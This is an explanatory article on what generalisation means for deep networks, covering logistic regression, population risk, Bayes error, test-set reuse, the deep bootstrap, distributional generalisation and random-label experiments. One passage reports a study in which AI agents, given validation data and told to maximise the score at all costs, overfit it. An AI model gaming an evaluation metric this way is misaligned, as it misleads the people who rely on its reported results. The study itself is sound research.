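# What generalisation means for deep networks, and when and why it fails

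## Logistic regression, deep networks and the idea of a target function

A machine learning model generalises if what it learned from its training examples also applies to cases it has not seen. A spam filter trained on last month's messages generalises if it sorts next month's correctly. Deep neural networks, the kind of model used in today's image recognisers, chatbots and picture generators, often generalise well, and researchers disagree about why. Much of the disagreement is about how closely these networks resemble logistic regression, a far simpler method for sorting things into classes, and whether the data contain any rule to learn.

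### Logistic regression

Logistic regression takes an input described by a list of numbers, its features, and returns the probability that the input belongs to a given class. The model has one weight for each feature, collected in a vector w, and one constant b, the bias. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results together with b, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

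p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The total w·x + b is the log-odds of the class, ln(p / (1 − p)), so raising a feature by one unit adds that feature's weight to the log-odds, whatever values the other features have. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a film review represented by six numbers, including a count of positive words (weight 2.5) and a count of negative words (weight −5.0). The review has three positive words and two negative ones. Together with the other four features, these counts give a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable.

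Training chooses w and b so that the predicted probabilities fit the known labels. The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, which for a label y of 0 or 1 is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. One of the two terms is zero for each example, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is (p − y)x, the error times the input.

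With w = (2, −1), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so p = 0.731. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the true label is 1, and 1.313 if it is 0. With y = 1, the gradient with respect to w is (0.731 − 1)(1, 1) = (−0.269, −0.269). Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, and a step of size 0.1 gives w = (2.027, −0.973) and b = 0.027. For the same input, the model now gives p = 0.747 and a loss of 0.292. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on one example or a small batch at a time, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The loss for logistic regression is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

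With more than two classes, each class k gets its own weights and score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. The number of classes can be very large. Jurafsky and Martin treat a language model as a classifier of this kind, with every word in the vocabulary as a class and the text so far as the input.

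### From logistic regression to a deep classifier

Logistic regression cannot separate every pair of classes, because the points where p = 0.5 always form a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions. The smallest example it cannot separate has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one input is 1. No line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

New features solve the problem. Let φ₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and φ₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and apply logistic regression to these two numbers with the log-odds 2φ₁ − 4φ₂ − 1. The log-odds are +1 for the two mixed inputs and −1 for the other two, so all four points are classified correctly. φ₁ and φ₂ form a hidden layer, in which each feature is a simple nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs. A deep network stacks many such layers, and each layer computes its features from the outputs of the previous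 one. If φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, the classifier is softmax(Wφ(x) + b), which is logistic regression on φ(x).

As *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems* (2018) explains, ordinary logistic regression needs someone to specify φ in advance, whereas a multi-layer network learns the features and the final linear classifier together. Training still uses gradient descent. Backpropagation applies the chain rule to pass the error p − y from the output back through the layers, which gives the gradient for each weight. But the loss is no longer convex, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to reach the best weights.

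Hidden layers also remove nearly every limit on what the model can represent. Carnegie Mellon's *Neural Networks* (2022), a set of lecture notes, describes adding the first hidden layer as a move from "basically linear" to "basically anything". With enough hidden units, a network can approximate any smooth function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training will find them or that a network using them will predict correctly outside the training data.

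### Risk, overparameterisation and interpolation

Gradient descent can measure and reduce the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples. But users of a model care about the population risk, which EPFL's *Mathematics of Data* (2021) defines as the expected loss on a fresh example from the same unknown probability distribution that produced the training sample. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, although people use "generalization error" for both this difference and the test error itself, according to slides from Columbia University (2020). Nobody can compute the population risk directly, so practitioners estimate it by measuring the average loss or the share of mistakes on a test set, which is kept out of training.

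All this assumes that both samples come from one fixed distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify this assumption, even in principle. They start instead from two concrete datasets and bound the loss on the second by the loss on the first plus a measure of their dissimilarity. They use probability only afterwards, to describe when the dissimilarity is likely to be small. Their point matters most when a model is applied to data from another time or place. When the training and test sets come from a random split of the same data, the split itself supplies much of what the usual theory needs.

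*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the classical question as how large a sample must be before minimising the empirical risk gives a population risk close to the best the model class can achieve. The traditional advice was to keep the number of parameters well below the amount of data. *From logistic regression to AI* (Cook) cites a rule of thumb of ten events per parameter, under which a clinical trial with 200 patients, a fifth of whom have the outcome, supports a model with four parameters. Deep networks often break this rule by a wide margin. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units already has about three million weights. Such a model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the training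 data. The term suits language models less well because, by Cook's rough figure, they train on about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter and so have many more labels than weights.

An overparameterised network can usually interpolate, that is, fit every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. A classifier that interpolates makes no mistakes on the training set, though its cross-entropy only approaches zero because sigmoid and softmax outputs never quite reach 1. Interpolating does not rule out generalising. The nearest-neighbour rule is little more than rote learning, since it stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. Yet according to the Carnegie Mellon notes, with enough data and under reasonable continuity assumptions, its error is at most twice that of the best possible rule. Countless rules fit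 the same training data but disagree on other inputs, so generalisation depends on which of them the learner picks. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these rules is its inductive bias.

### The target function, and cases without one

The target function is the rule that gives the right output for every input. Whether such a rule exists depends on the task.

In the simplest case, each input has one correct output, and a pattern connects inputs to outputs. For example, the target function might label each whole number as even or odd. A learner that finds the pattern from a few hundred examples can label every other whole number correctly.

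Often, though, the same input goes with different outputs. In lecture slides at the California Institute of Technology, Yaser Abu-Mostafa gives the example of two credit-card applicants with identical records. Both are 23 years old, with a salary of $30,000, one year in the job and debts of $15,000. One turns out to be a good customer and the other does not, so no function of the record can predict both outcomes correctly. Abu-Mostafa therefore replaces y = f(x) with a target distribution P(y | x), the probability of each output given the input. A deterministic function is the special case in which one output has all the probability. Cross-entropy suits this situation well. If 80% of applicants with a certain record repay, the expected loss for that record is lowest, at about 0.50, when the model predicts p = 0.8. Further training cannot reduce the loss below that level.

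Some classification errors are also unavoidable. For applicants with that record, the best classifier predicts repayment every time and is wrong about a fifth of them. The average of this unavoidable error rate over all inputs is the Bayes error, and no predictor using the same inputs can have a lower error rate, however large the network. For two classes, the Bayes error equals the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), where η(x) is the true probability of the first class given input x.

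Estimating the Bayes error is harder than defining it. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, animals and everything else, and estimated η for each of the 10,000 test images from roughly 50 human judgements per image. The resulting estimate of the Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, which would be impossible if both numbers concerned the same labels. The limited number of judgements cannot explain this, because the researchers prove that it biases the estimate downwards. They attribute the гap to the human judges having seen the images after they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the original labels in effect date from before the shrinking. The judges were therefore uncertain about a different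 labelling task. The Bayes error depends on how the labels are produced as well as on the images.

Finally, there may be no rule to learn. Suppose someone labels photographs by drawing one of ten class names from a hat, with a new draw each time. The picture gives no information about the label, so the Bayes error is 90%. A list of people's birthdays is a function with zero Bayes error, because each person has exactly one birthday, but a learner can still infer almost nothing about the next entry from a thousand others. In both cases, a network with enough weights can memorise the examples it has seen, but this doesn't help it predict new ones.

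Some authors would extend the doubt to the middle case. *Which distribution were you sampled from?* (2024) argues that assuming a true P(y | x) exists is problematic, especially in social settings. It describes such distributions as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and other very stable set-ups, but says learning theory can work with finite populations instead. In the credit example, each applicant either repays or does not, and the probability attached to a record depends on what the bank chose to write down. If the bank added a column for family wealth, the two applicants with identical records might no longer match. For prediction, P(y | x) can still be a good summary of how often an outcome occurs in a given group, as long as nobody mistakes it for a fixed property of the applicants.

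### Three senses in which a network may resemble logistic regression

Here, "extended logistic regression" means any description of a deep network as logistic regression on many, possibly learned, features. The term is not established, and the descriptions it covers differ considerably in the strength of their claims.

Some comparisons between logistic regression and deep networks concern the architecture. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) calls a softmax network equivalent to logistic regression on the features from its hidden layers, and an astronomy paper, *Photometric Completeness Modelled With Neural Networks* (2024), describes networks in much the same way. Carpenter (2025), in *It's all neural nets to me*, presents the deep network as a "drop-in generalization" of the weighted sum in a regression model. Jurafsky and Martin go a little further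 and describe logistic regression classifiers "stacked on top of each other", which is literally true only if the hidden units also use the sigmoid. The architectural comparison is correct for any network that ends in a softmax layer, but it implies very little, because φ, the feature map computed by the hidden layers, can be almost any function.

A stronger claim is that a network in training behaves like a regression on fixed features. This is exactly true when the hidden weights keep their random initial values and only the last layer is trained. When all the layers train together, it holds only to the extent that the features φ barely change. Theorists make this condition precise with the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs computed from the network's gradients. Zhao cautions that a theorem proved for this regime may explain why very wide networks reach a low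 training loss without explaining how networks learn features.

Networks and regressions can also be compared by how their test error responds to more data, more parameters or noisier labels. A network could change its features a great deal and still resemble a regression in this way. In the blog post *Generalized linear neural network models*, Carpenter sees "no fundamental difference" between a neural network and hand-built combinations of variables, and notes that double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows, also occurs in ordinary regression. When a reader objected that severe overparameterisation and training in small batches matter in their own right, Carpenter agreed that he was "glossing over a world of differences" to bring out the common structure. Cook stresses the difference, answering the saying that networks are "just" logistic regression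 with "more is different". Neither argument settles the question, because neither a shared formula nor a difference in size shows whether two models err alike on new data.

These comparisons lead to three views of why deep networks generalise. The first is that they do so for the same reasons as ordinary statistical models, and a deep network is in effect a large extension of logistic regression. The second is that their success depends on learning features and algorithms that no regression on fixed features has. The third is that a good test score does not show which rule a network learned, so two networks with the same score may behave differently when the data change.

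## What is measured when a network is said to generalise

People who say a network generalises may have any of several measurements in mind, and a network can do well on one and badly on another. The two most common measurements are the generalisation gap and the population risk.

### A small gap and a low error

Suppose two classes of pictures are equally common and easy to tell apart, and someone flips 10% of the labels at random in both the training and test sets. The nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on the training pictures. It gives a new picture the label of the closest training picture, which nearly always shows the same class. That label disagrees with the test label when exactly one of the two has been flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The test error is therefore about 18%, and since the training error is zero, the gap between training and test error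 is also about 18 points.

A rule that always answers "class A" is wrong on half of each set, so, apart from chance variation, it has no gap even though it is useless. The best possible rule names the true class and is wrong only on the flipped labels, which make up 10% of each set, so it has no gap either. These figures also depend on whether the test set contains flipped labels. With clean test labels, the nearest-neighbour rule would be wrong 10% of the time and the best rule would never be wrong.

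The same contrast appears with real networks. Khatri (2017), in *Preventing Overfitting in Deep Learning Using Differential Privacy*, trained a small network separately on each tenth of a synthetic two-class dataset and then measured its error on the whole dataset. Ordinary gradient descent reached zero training error every time, but the average error on the whole dataset was 37.6%. Khatri also tried differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise to the gradients. At one noise setting, the average gap between training error and error on the whole dataset shrank from 37.6 points to 9.9, but the average error on the whole dataset rose to 42.3%. One of those ten networks had a gap of only 0.2 points because it did no better than chance on either set, with an error of 50.2% on its training data and 50.0% on the whole dataset.

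The gap between training and test accuracy can also barely change while both improve substantially. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, compared twelve networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet, an early deep network, correctly classified 73.2% of the training images and 56.6% of the validation images, which in practice serve as ImageNet's test set. The later ResNeXt correctly classified 95.5% and 79.3%. The validation error fell by more than half, but the gap only narrowed from 16.7 percentage points to 16.3.

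### Within α, with probability 1 − β

A training sample is partly a matter of luck, so a small gap in one run guarantees little. Learning theory therefore attaches a probability to the gap. In the definition that Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, call traditional, a learning algorithm is (α, β)-generalising if, for every distribution of labelled examples,

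Pr[ |err(h) − err(S, h)| ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − β

Here S is the random training sample, h is the rule that the algorithm returns, err(S, h) is the error of h on the sample, and err(h) is its error on the whole distribution. The tolerated gap between the two errors is α, and β is the probability of exceeding it.

Khatri's ten noisy runs give a rough idea of how to measure this. Seven had a gap of at most 0.12, so for α = 0.12 the estimate of β is 0.3. The ordinary runs all had gaps well above 0.12, so their estimated β is 1. But these estimates are for one synthetic distribution, and the definition covers all distributions, so only a proof can establish that a method satisfies it.

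The constant guess satisfies this definition. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is stricter. It assumes that a target function from a known class of rules produced all the labels, and it requires err(h) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − β. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, that assumption fails, and no learner can get the error below 10%. Agnostic learning drops the assumption and requires only err(h) ≤ OPT + α, where OPT is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves. With the flipped labels, OPT is 10% for a class that contains the true rule.

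Cummings and colleagues call the traditional notion of generalisation "surprisingly brittle". It allows a learner to encode the whole training set in the rule it returns, and anyone who uses that rule can then overfit as much as they like. A similar danger arises when a researcher repeatedly chooses models by their score on one held-out set, because each score reveals some information about that set, which then influences the next choice.

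### Test error as an estimate

If a model is chosen without looking at the test set, the standard error of its measured error rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of independent test items. With 10,000 items and an error rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4.6% to 5.4%. Two models that differ by 0.1 percentage points on such a test are hard to tell apart.

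Choosing the best of many models widens the margin of error, but slowly. For k models fixed in advance and tested on n items, all k measured error rates lie within √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 3.0 for a million. If researchers look at each score before designing the next model, k must include every model they might have built after any possible series of scores, and the margin soon becomes too wide to be useful.

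By the late 2010s, researchers had been reusing the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of networks. They extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could, including the labelling instructions, and reported accuracy drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

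The old and new scores could differ for three reasons. Researchers may have fitted their models to the old test images, the new images may come from a slightly different distribution, or chance may have produced an unusual sample. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point at most. Later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning, lost less accuracy than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if fitting to the old test images were the cause. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was close to 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so each extra point on the old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

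Much of the ImageNet drop came from a statistical bias in how the replication matched the difficulty of the old and new images. The replication used selection frequency for this, a measure of image quality based on human judgements. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured these frequencies again and corrected for the bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. This also affects how to read Rohlfs, who counts the whole difference between training accuracy and accuracy on the new images, nearly 30 points for AlexNet, as overfitting. About 13 of those points are the replication drop, and most of that is weak evidence about the networks.

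Reuse appears to have done less damage on other benchmarks, too, than the theory allows. On Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, thousands of teams may tune their entries against one public leaderboard. Public rankings were still a good guide to rankings on private data, according to a study cited in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025).

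In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate in each run. They compared the combination that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on small language tasks. When every model was tuned on the test set, three of the five rankings stayed the same, and in each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapped places. But random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next settings, so the experiment leaves out the step-by-step tuning that worries theorists most.

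*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies step-by-step tuning with AI agents as the researchers. One agent improved a model over many rounds by checking its score on a validation set. Another agent condensed the winning strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from only the note and the training data. Across eight datasets, the rebuilt models largely matched the originals. This suggests why reusing a validation set does so little harm. There are only a limited number of possible notes that short, and that number replaces k in the formula above.

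In a second experiment, agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh improvement, and the guaranteed margin is 4.7 points. The agents did about as well as they had with full scores. Agents could still overfit. When the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded models scored more than 10% better on validation data than on untouched data. That advantage disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the models from short notes.

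### Reused examples and fresh ones

For a network that interpolates, splitting the test error into training error plus gap achieves nothing. The training error is zero, so the gap is simply the test error under another name. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, suggest comparing two training runs instead. In the "Real World" run, the network passes over a fixed training set many times. In the "Ideal World" run, the same network takes the same number of steps but sees new examples at each one, so gradient descent works directly on the population risk. This gives

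real test error = ideal test error + bootstrap error

The ideal test error shows how fast the network learns when data are unlimited. The bootstrap error is the price of reusing examples.

Comparing a network trained on repeated images with one trained only on fresh images takes a great deal of data. A hundred passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 correspond to five million fresh images, which do not exist. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make six million similar images and an accurate classifier to label them. They measured each network's soft error, which is one minus the average probability it gave to the correct label, and stopped both training runs once the run with repeated images had a training error of 1%. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the two soft errors were often within 3% of each other.

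The comparison also gives a new explanation of why some architectures generalise better. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image. A fully connected network can represent everything its convolutional counterpart can. Both reached nearly zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on the test set. It also learned faster on fresh data, and for both networks the real and ideal test errors were nearly equal. On this view, explaining why a network generalises from limited data largely means explaining why it learns quickly from unlimited data, which is still an open question.

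Nakkiran and colleagues found exceptions where the bootstrap error was larger, as with small samples or without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). It can be large even in linear regression. The two runs can also differ on other measures, such as test loss, which diverged sharply because a network that keeps training on the same examples makes increasingly confident predictions.

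When a model makes only one pass over its data, the classical gap nearly vanishes. Each example is new to the network, so its loss before the weights are updated is an unbiased estimate of the current population risk. Averaged over recent examples, this training loss almost equals the test loss, however good or bad the model is. Many large language models are trained in roughly this way. A small gap in such a model mainly reflects fresh data, so the loss itself is the informative figure. A gap can reappear if the loss on the same examples is measured again after training, since the model may have memorised some of them.

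### Errors that carry over

Two classifiers can have the same test error rate but make quite different mistakes. In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), Nakkiran and Bansal showed this by grouping the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, then relabelling 30% of the training cats as objects. Cats are a tenth of the images, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. No label identified an image as a cat. After the network was trained to fit every label, it classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects but rarely misclassified other animals.

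The best possible classifier would call every cat an animal, since most cats have that label. The network behaved more as if it sampled each answer from P(y | x), the probabilities of the labels given the picture. With 10% of labels flipped, such a sampler disagrees with a noisy test label 18% of the time, as does the nearest-neighbour rule.

The formal definition compares many quantities instead of only error rates. It uses a family of functions T(x, ŷ) of an input and its predicted label, each with values between 0 and 1. A classifier generalises distributionally with respect to this family if every T has nearly the same average on the training inputs as on the test inputs. If the family contains only the function that is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise, the definition reduces to a small generalisation gap. Adding a function that is 1 when the network labels a cat as an object,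 and 0 otherwise, makes the definition cover the experiment as well.

The match cannot hold for every function, because the network would then reproduce each label exactly. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that it holds for any grouping of the inputs that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples. For example, AlexNet names the right ImageNet category only 56.5% of the time but tells dogs from other things with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, though it often picks the wrong dogs. The cat result disappears with a simple fully connected network, which cannot tell cats from dogs well enough, and when training stops before the network has fitted the wrong labels. Nakkiran and Bansal prove their conjecture for the nearest-neighbour rule under mild conditions, but the support for it in deep networks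 is experimental.

### New distributions, combinations and tasks

So far the training and test data have come from the same source, or one meant to be the same. Performance under distribution shift is the average loss on data from a different source, and measuring it requires a second labelled dataset. The inputs may change while P(y | x) stays the same, as when a network trained on daytime photographs is tested on night-time ones. P(y | x) may also change. Rohlfs gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu cases in the United States from search activity and grew less accurate in later seasons as people's searches changed. A low test error on the original data does not show whether accuracy will fall after such a shift. No single number measures how well a model handles shift, because the result depends on the new dataset.

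Compositional generalisation is the narrower ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has learned to carry out "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" might be tested on "jump twice". The experimenter must control which combinations appear in training, and a rule must determine the right answer for the ones left out. Such control is difficult for a model trained on much of the internet, since nobody may know which combinations it has already seen.

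Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on language processing, with 619 experiments between them, and found no agreement on what good generalisation means. They sort experiments along five dimensions:

- the motive, such as practical use or comparison with people
- the type of generalisation: compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, or robustness
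- the kind of shift between the datasets
- whether that shift is natural or artificial
- where in the process it occurs, for example between pretraining (the initial training on a very large body of text) and testing

One argument against relying on random splits is that models with excellent scores on them have often failed on other data. Some had learned shortcuts that worked only on the dataset they were trained on. Scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 to over 90 in less than a year, while other studies kept finding such failures.

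Rohlfs instead orders the types of generalisation by their distance from the training data. New samples are the closest, followed by new distributions, domains, tasks and kinds of input, and then by what he calls scopes, which are complex uses that require understanding. This scale is simpler but less precise, since an experiment can be close to the training data in one respect and far from it in another.

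François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues against using skill as the measure of intelligence, because unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can make a system very good at a task even if it hardly generalises. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks demand. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. The definition addresses a weakness of ordinary test scores, but it is difficult to apply to a large language model because the model's prior knowledge is hard to estimate.

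### Approximation, optimisation and generalisation

A network can give a wrong answer on new data because its architecture cannot represent the right rule, because training failed to find it, or because the network failed to generalise. Isola (2024) separates these causes in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by asking how good a model the architecture can represent, how well training minimises the empirical risk, and how far the empirical risk is from the population risk.

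One common way to turn these questions into a sum uses four levels of population risk. R* is the lowest risk that any predictor can have, R(f_F) the risk of the best rule that the network can represent, R(f_S) the risk of the rule that best fits the training sample, and R(f) the risk of the rule that training in fact produced. Then

R(f) − R* = [R(f_F) − R*] + [R(f_S) − R(f_F)] + [R(f) − R(f_S)]

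The brackets contain, in order, the approximation error, the generalisation error (many textbooks say "estimation error") and the optimisation error. In the example with 10% flipped labels, R* is 10%. The constant guess has a risk of 50%, and all 40 points above R* are approximation error, because a constant cannot represent the classes. The nearest-neighbour rule can represent any labelling and fits its sample perfectly, so its 8 points above R* are all generalisation error.

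Logistic regression has the same problem with the earlier task, in which the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the four possible input pairs are equally common, it will get at least a quarter of its answers wrong in both training and testing, however much data it is trained on.

These three errors are harder to separate in large networks. An overparameterised network has many perfect fits to its sample, so no single f_S separates generalisation error from optimisation error. Zhao notes that distribution shift raises questions beyond these three. For example, a network trained on short arithmetic problems may have zero training error but high error on long problems. This could be a failure to generalise, or it could be that no setting of the network's weights would solve the long problems. Training a copy on long problems as well helps to distinguish these cases. If the copy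 solves new long problems, the architecture is capable of solving them and the original network failed to generalise. If it doesn't, the cause may be the architecture, the optimiser or too little data.

| Definition | What to measure | What it needs | Does it need a target function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low population risk | Average loss on a test set | Fresh labelled data from the same distribution | No, P(y given x) is enough |
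| Small generalisation gap | Test loss minus training loss | The training set and a test set | No |
| (α, β)-generalisation | How often the gap exceeds α over many training samples | Repeated sampling for an estimate, a proof for the guarantee | No |
| PAC learning | How often the population risk exceeds α | A known class of rules that contains the true one | Yes |
| Agnostic learning | Excess error over the best rule in a class | The error of that best rule, or a bound on it | No |
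| Small bootstrap error | Difference in soft error between training on reused and on fresh examples | Enough fresh examples for a full training run | No |
| Distributional generalisation | Predictions within groups of inputs, on training and test data | Groups that the network could learn to recognise | No |
| Performance under distribution shift | Average loss on data from another source | A second labelled dataset | No, but the labels must mean the same in both datasets |
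| Compositional generalisation | Accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts | Control over which combinations appear in training | Yes |
| Efficiency of acquiring skills | Skill gained on new tasks, relative to knowledge and practice | Unfamiliar tasks and an estimate of prior knowledge | Not one overall, but each task needs a way to score success |

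## The view that deep networks generalise as ordinary statistical models do

A network that can learn to classify new photographs well can also memorise its training photographs when their labels are meaningless. Many researchers concluded that statistics could not explain deep learning. Others replied that much simpler models behave the same way, and that decades-old theory explains both.

### Fitting random labels

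In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with each training label replaced by one of the ten classes chosen at random. The images, architectures and training settings stayed the same. Although random labels leave no rule to learn, the networks fitted nearly all of them, and training took only slightly longer.

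| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

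The networks could even fit images of random noise. When only some of the labels were random, they still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 restatement by the same researchers, reports that a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of 1.2 million random labels on ImageNet, with settings that had not been adjusted for the task.

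Regularisation covers any technique that discourages complicated fits, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. It helps these networks generalise, but it can't be the main reason they do. The networks in the table had good test scores on the true labels without weight decay or data augmentation. Adding both raised the small Inception network's test accuracy by only about three points, to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing all such techniques lowered accuracy by 18 points to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

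### Why the classical bounds become empty

Classical learning theory guarantees a small generalisation gap when the class of rules a learner can choose from is limited. One measure of the size of this class is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points to which the rules can assign every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can split three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a row, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. With VC dimension d and n examples, the guaranteed gap is roughly proportional to √(d ln n / n), so the guarantee is useful only when n is much larger than d. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters, as it does for the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

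Rademacher complexity measures more directly how well a class of rules can fit noise. Give each training input x_i a random label σ_i of +1 or −1, find the rule h in the class H that agrees best with these labels, and average the agreement over all random labellings:

complexity = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ]

The complexity is 0 for a single fixed rule and 1 for a class that can fit every labelling. For two-class problems, the bound on the test error is the training error plus this complexity and a small term for chance. Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes close to measuring the complexity, and the result suggests a value near 1, which makes the bound about 100% or more. The VC bound is also uninformative, because a class that can fit any labels on 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000.

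Gradient descent can reach rules that fit random labels as well as rules that fit the real ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the set of rules it can reach is therefore not simple, so the view can't be defended by counting only those rules instead of every rule the architecture can represent. The paper also notes that when 10% of labels are unavoidably wrong, a model that fits its training data perfectly has a gap of at least 10 points between training and test error, however much data it is trained on, so no valid bound on the gap can be smaller than that.

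None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which concern guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data. A class of rules too rich for such a guarantee may still do well on one kind of data, such as photographs. The experiment shows that an explanation of generalisation must include the data and how the learner chooses among rules that fit the training data perfectly, as well as the range of rules available.

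### A flexible model with a preference for simple fits

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that such an explanation has long existed. He says a model needs enough flexibility to fit almost anything and, among the solutions that fit, a preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. Unlike a hard bias, which excludes some solutions, a soft bias makes them less likely but leaves them available if they are needed to fit the data.

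Wilson's main illustration is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, fitted by minimising the error on the data plus a penalty that grows with the power of x. With the penalty Σ 2^j w_j², a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty on x, 8 on x³ and 32 on x⁵. Suppose the data are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both x and x³ pass through these points, and so does any mixture of the two whose coefficients sum to 1. The mixture with the smallest penalty is 0.8x + 0.2x³, with a penalty of 1.6, so the fitted curve is close to a straight line without being forced to be one. If we add the point (2, 2), the straight line is the only one of these mixtures that still fits.

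Wilson fitted a 150th-order polynomial with this penalty to data from two smooth curves and to pure noise. The polynomial followed the curves reasonably well and fitted the noise perfectly, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did with true and random labels. Wilson also compared three polynomials on 10 to 100 training points from functions of varying complexity. A 15th-order polynomial with a similar penalty did at least as well as a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every sample size.

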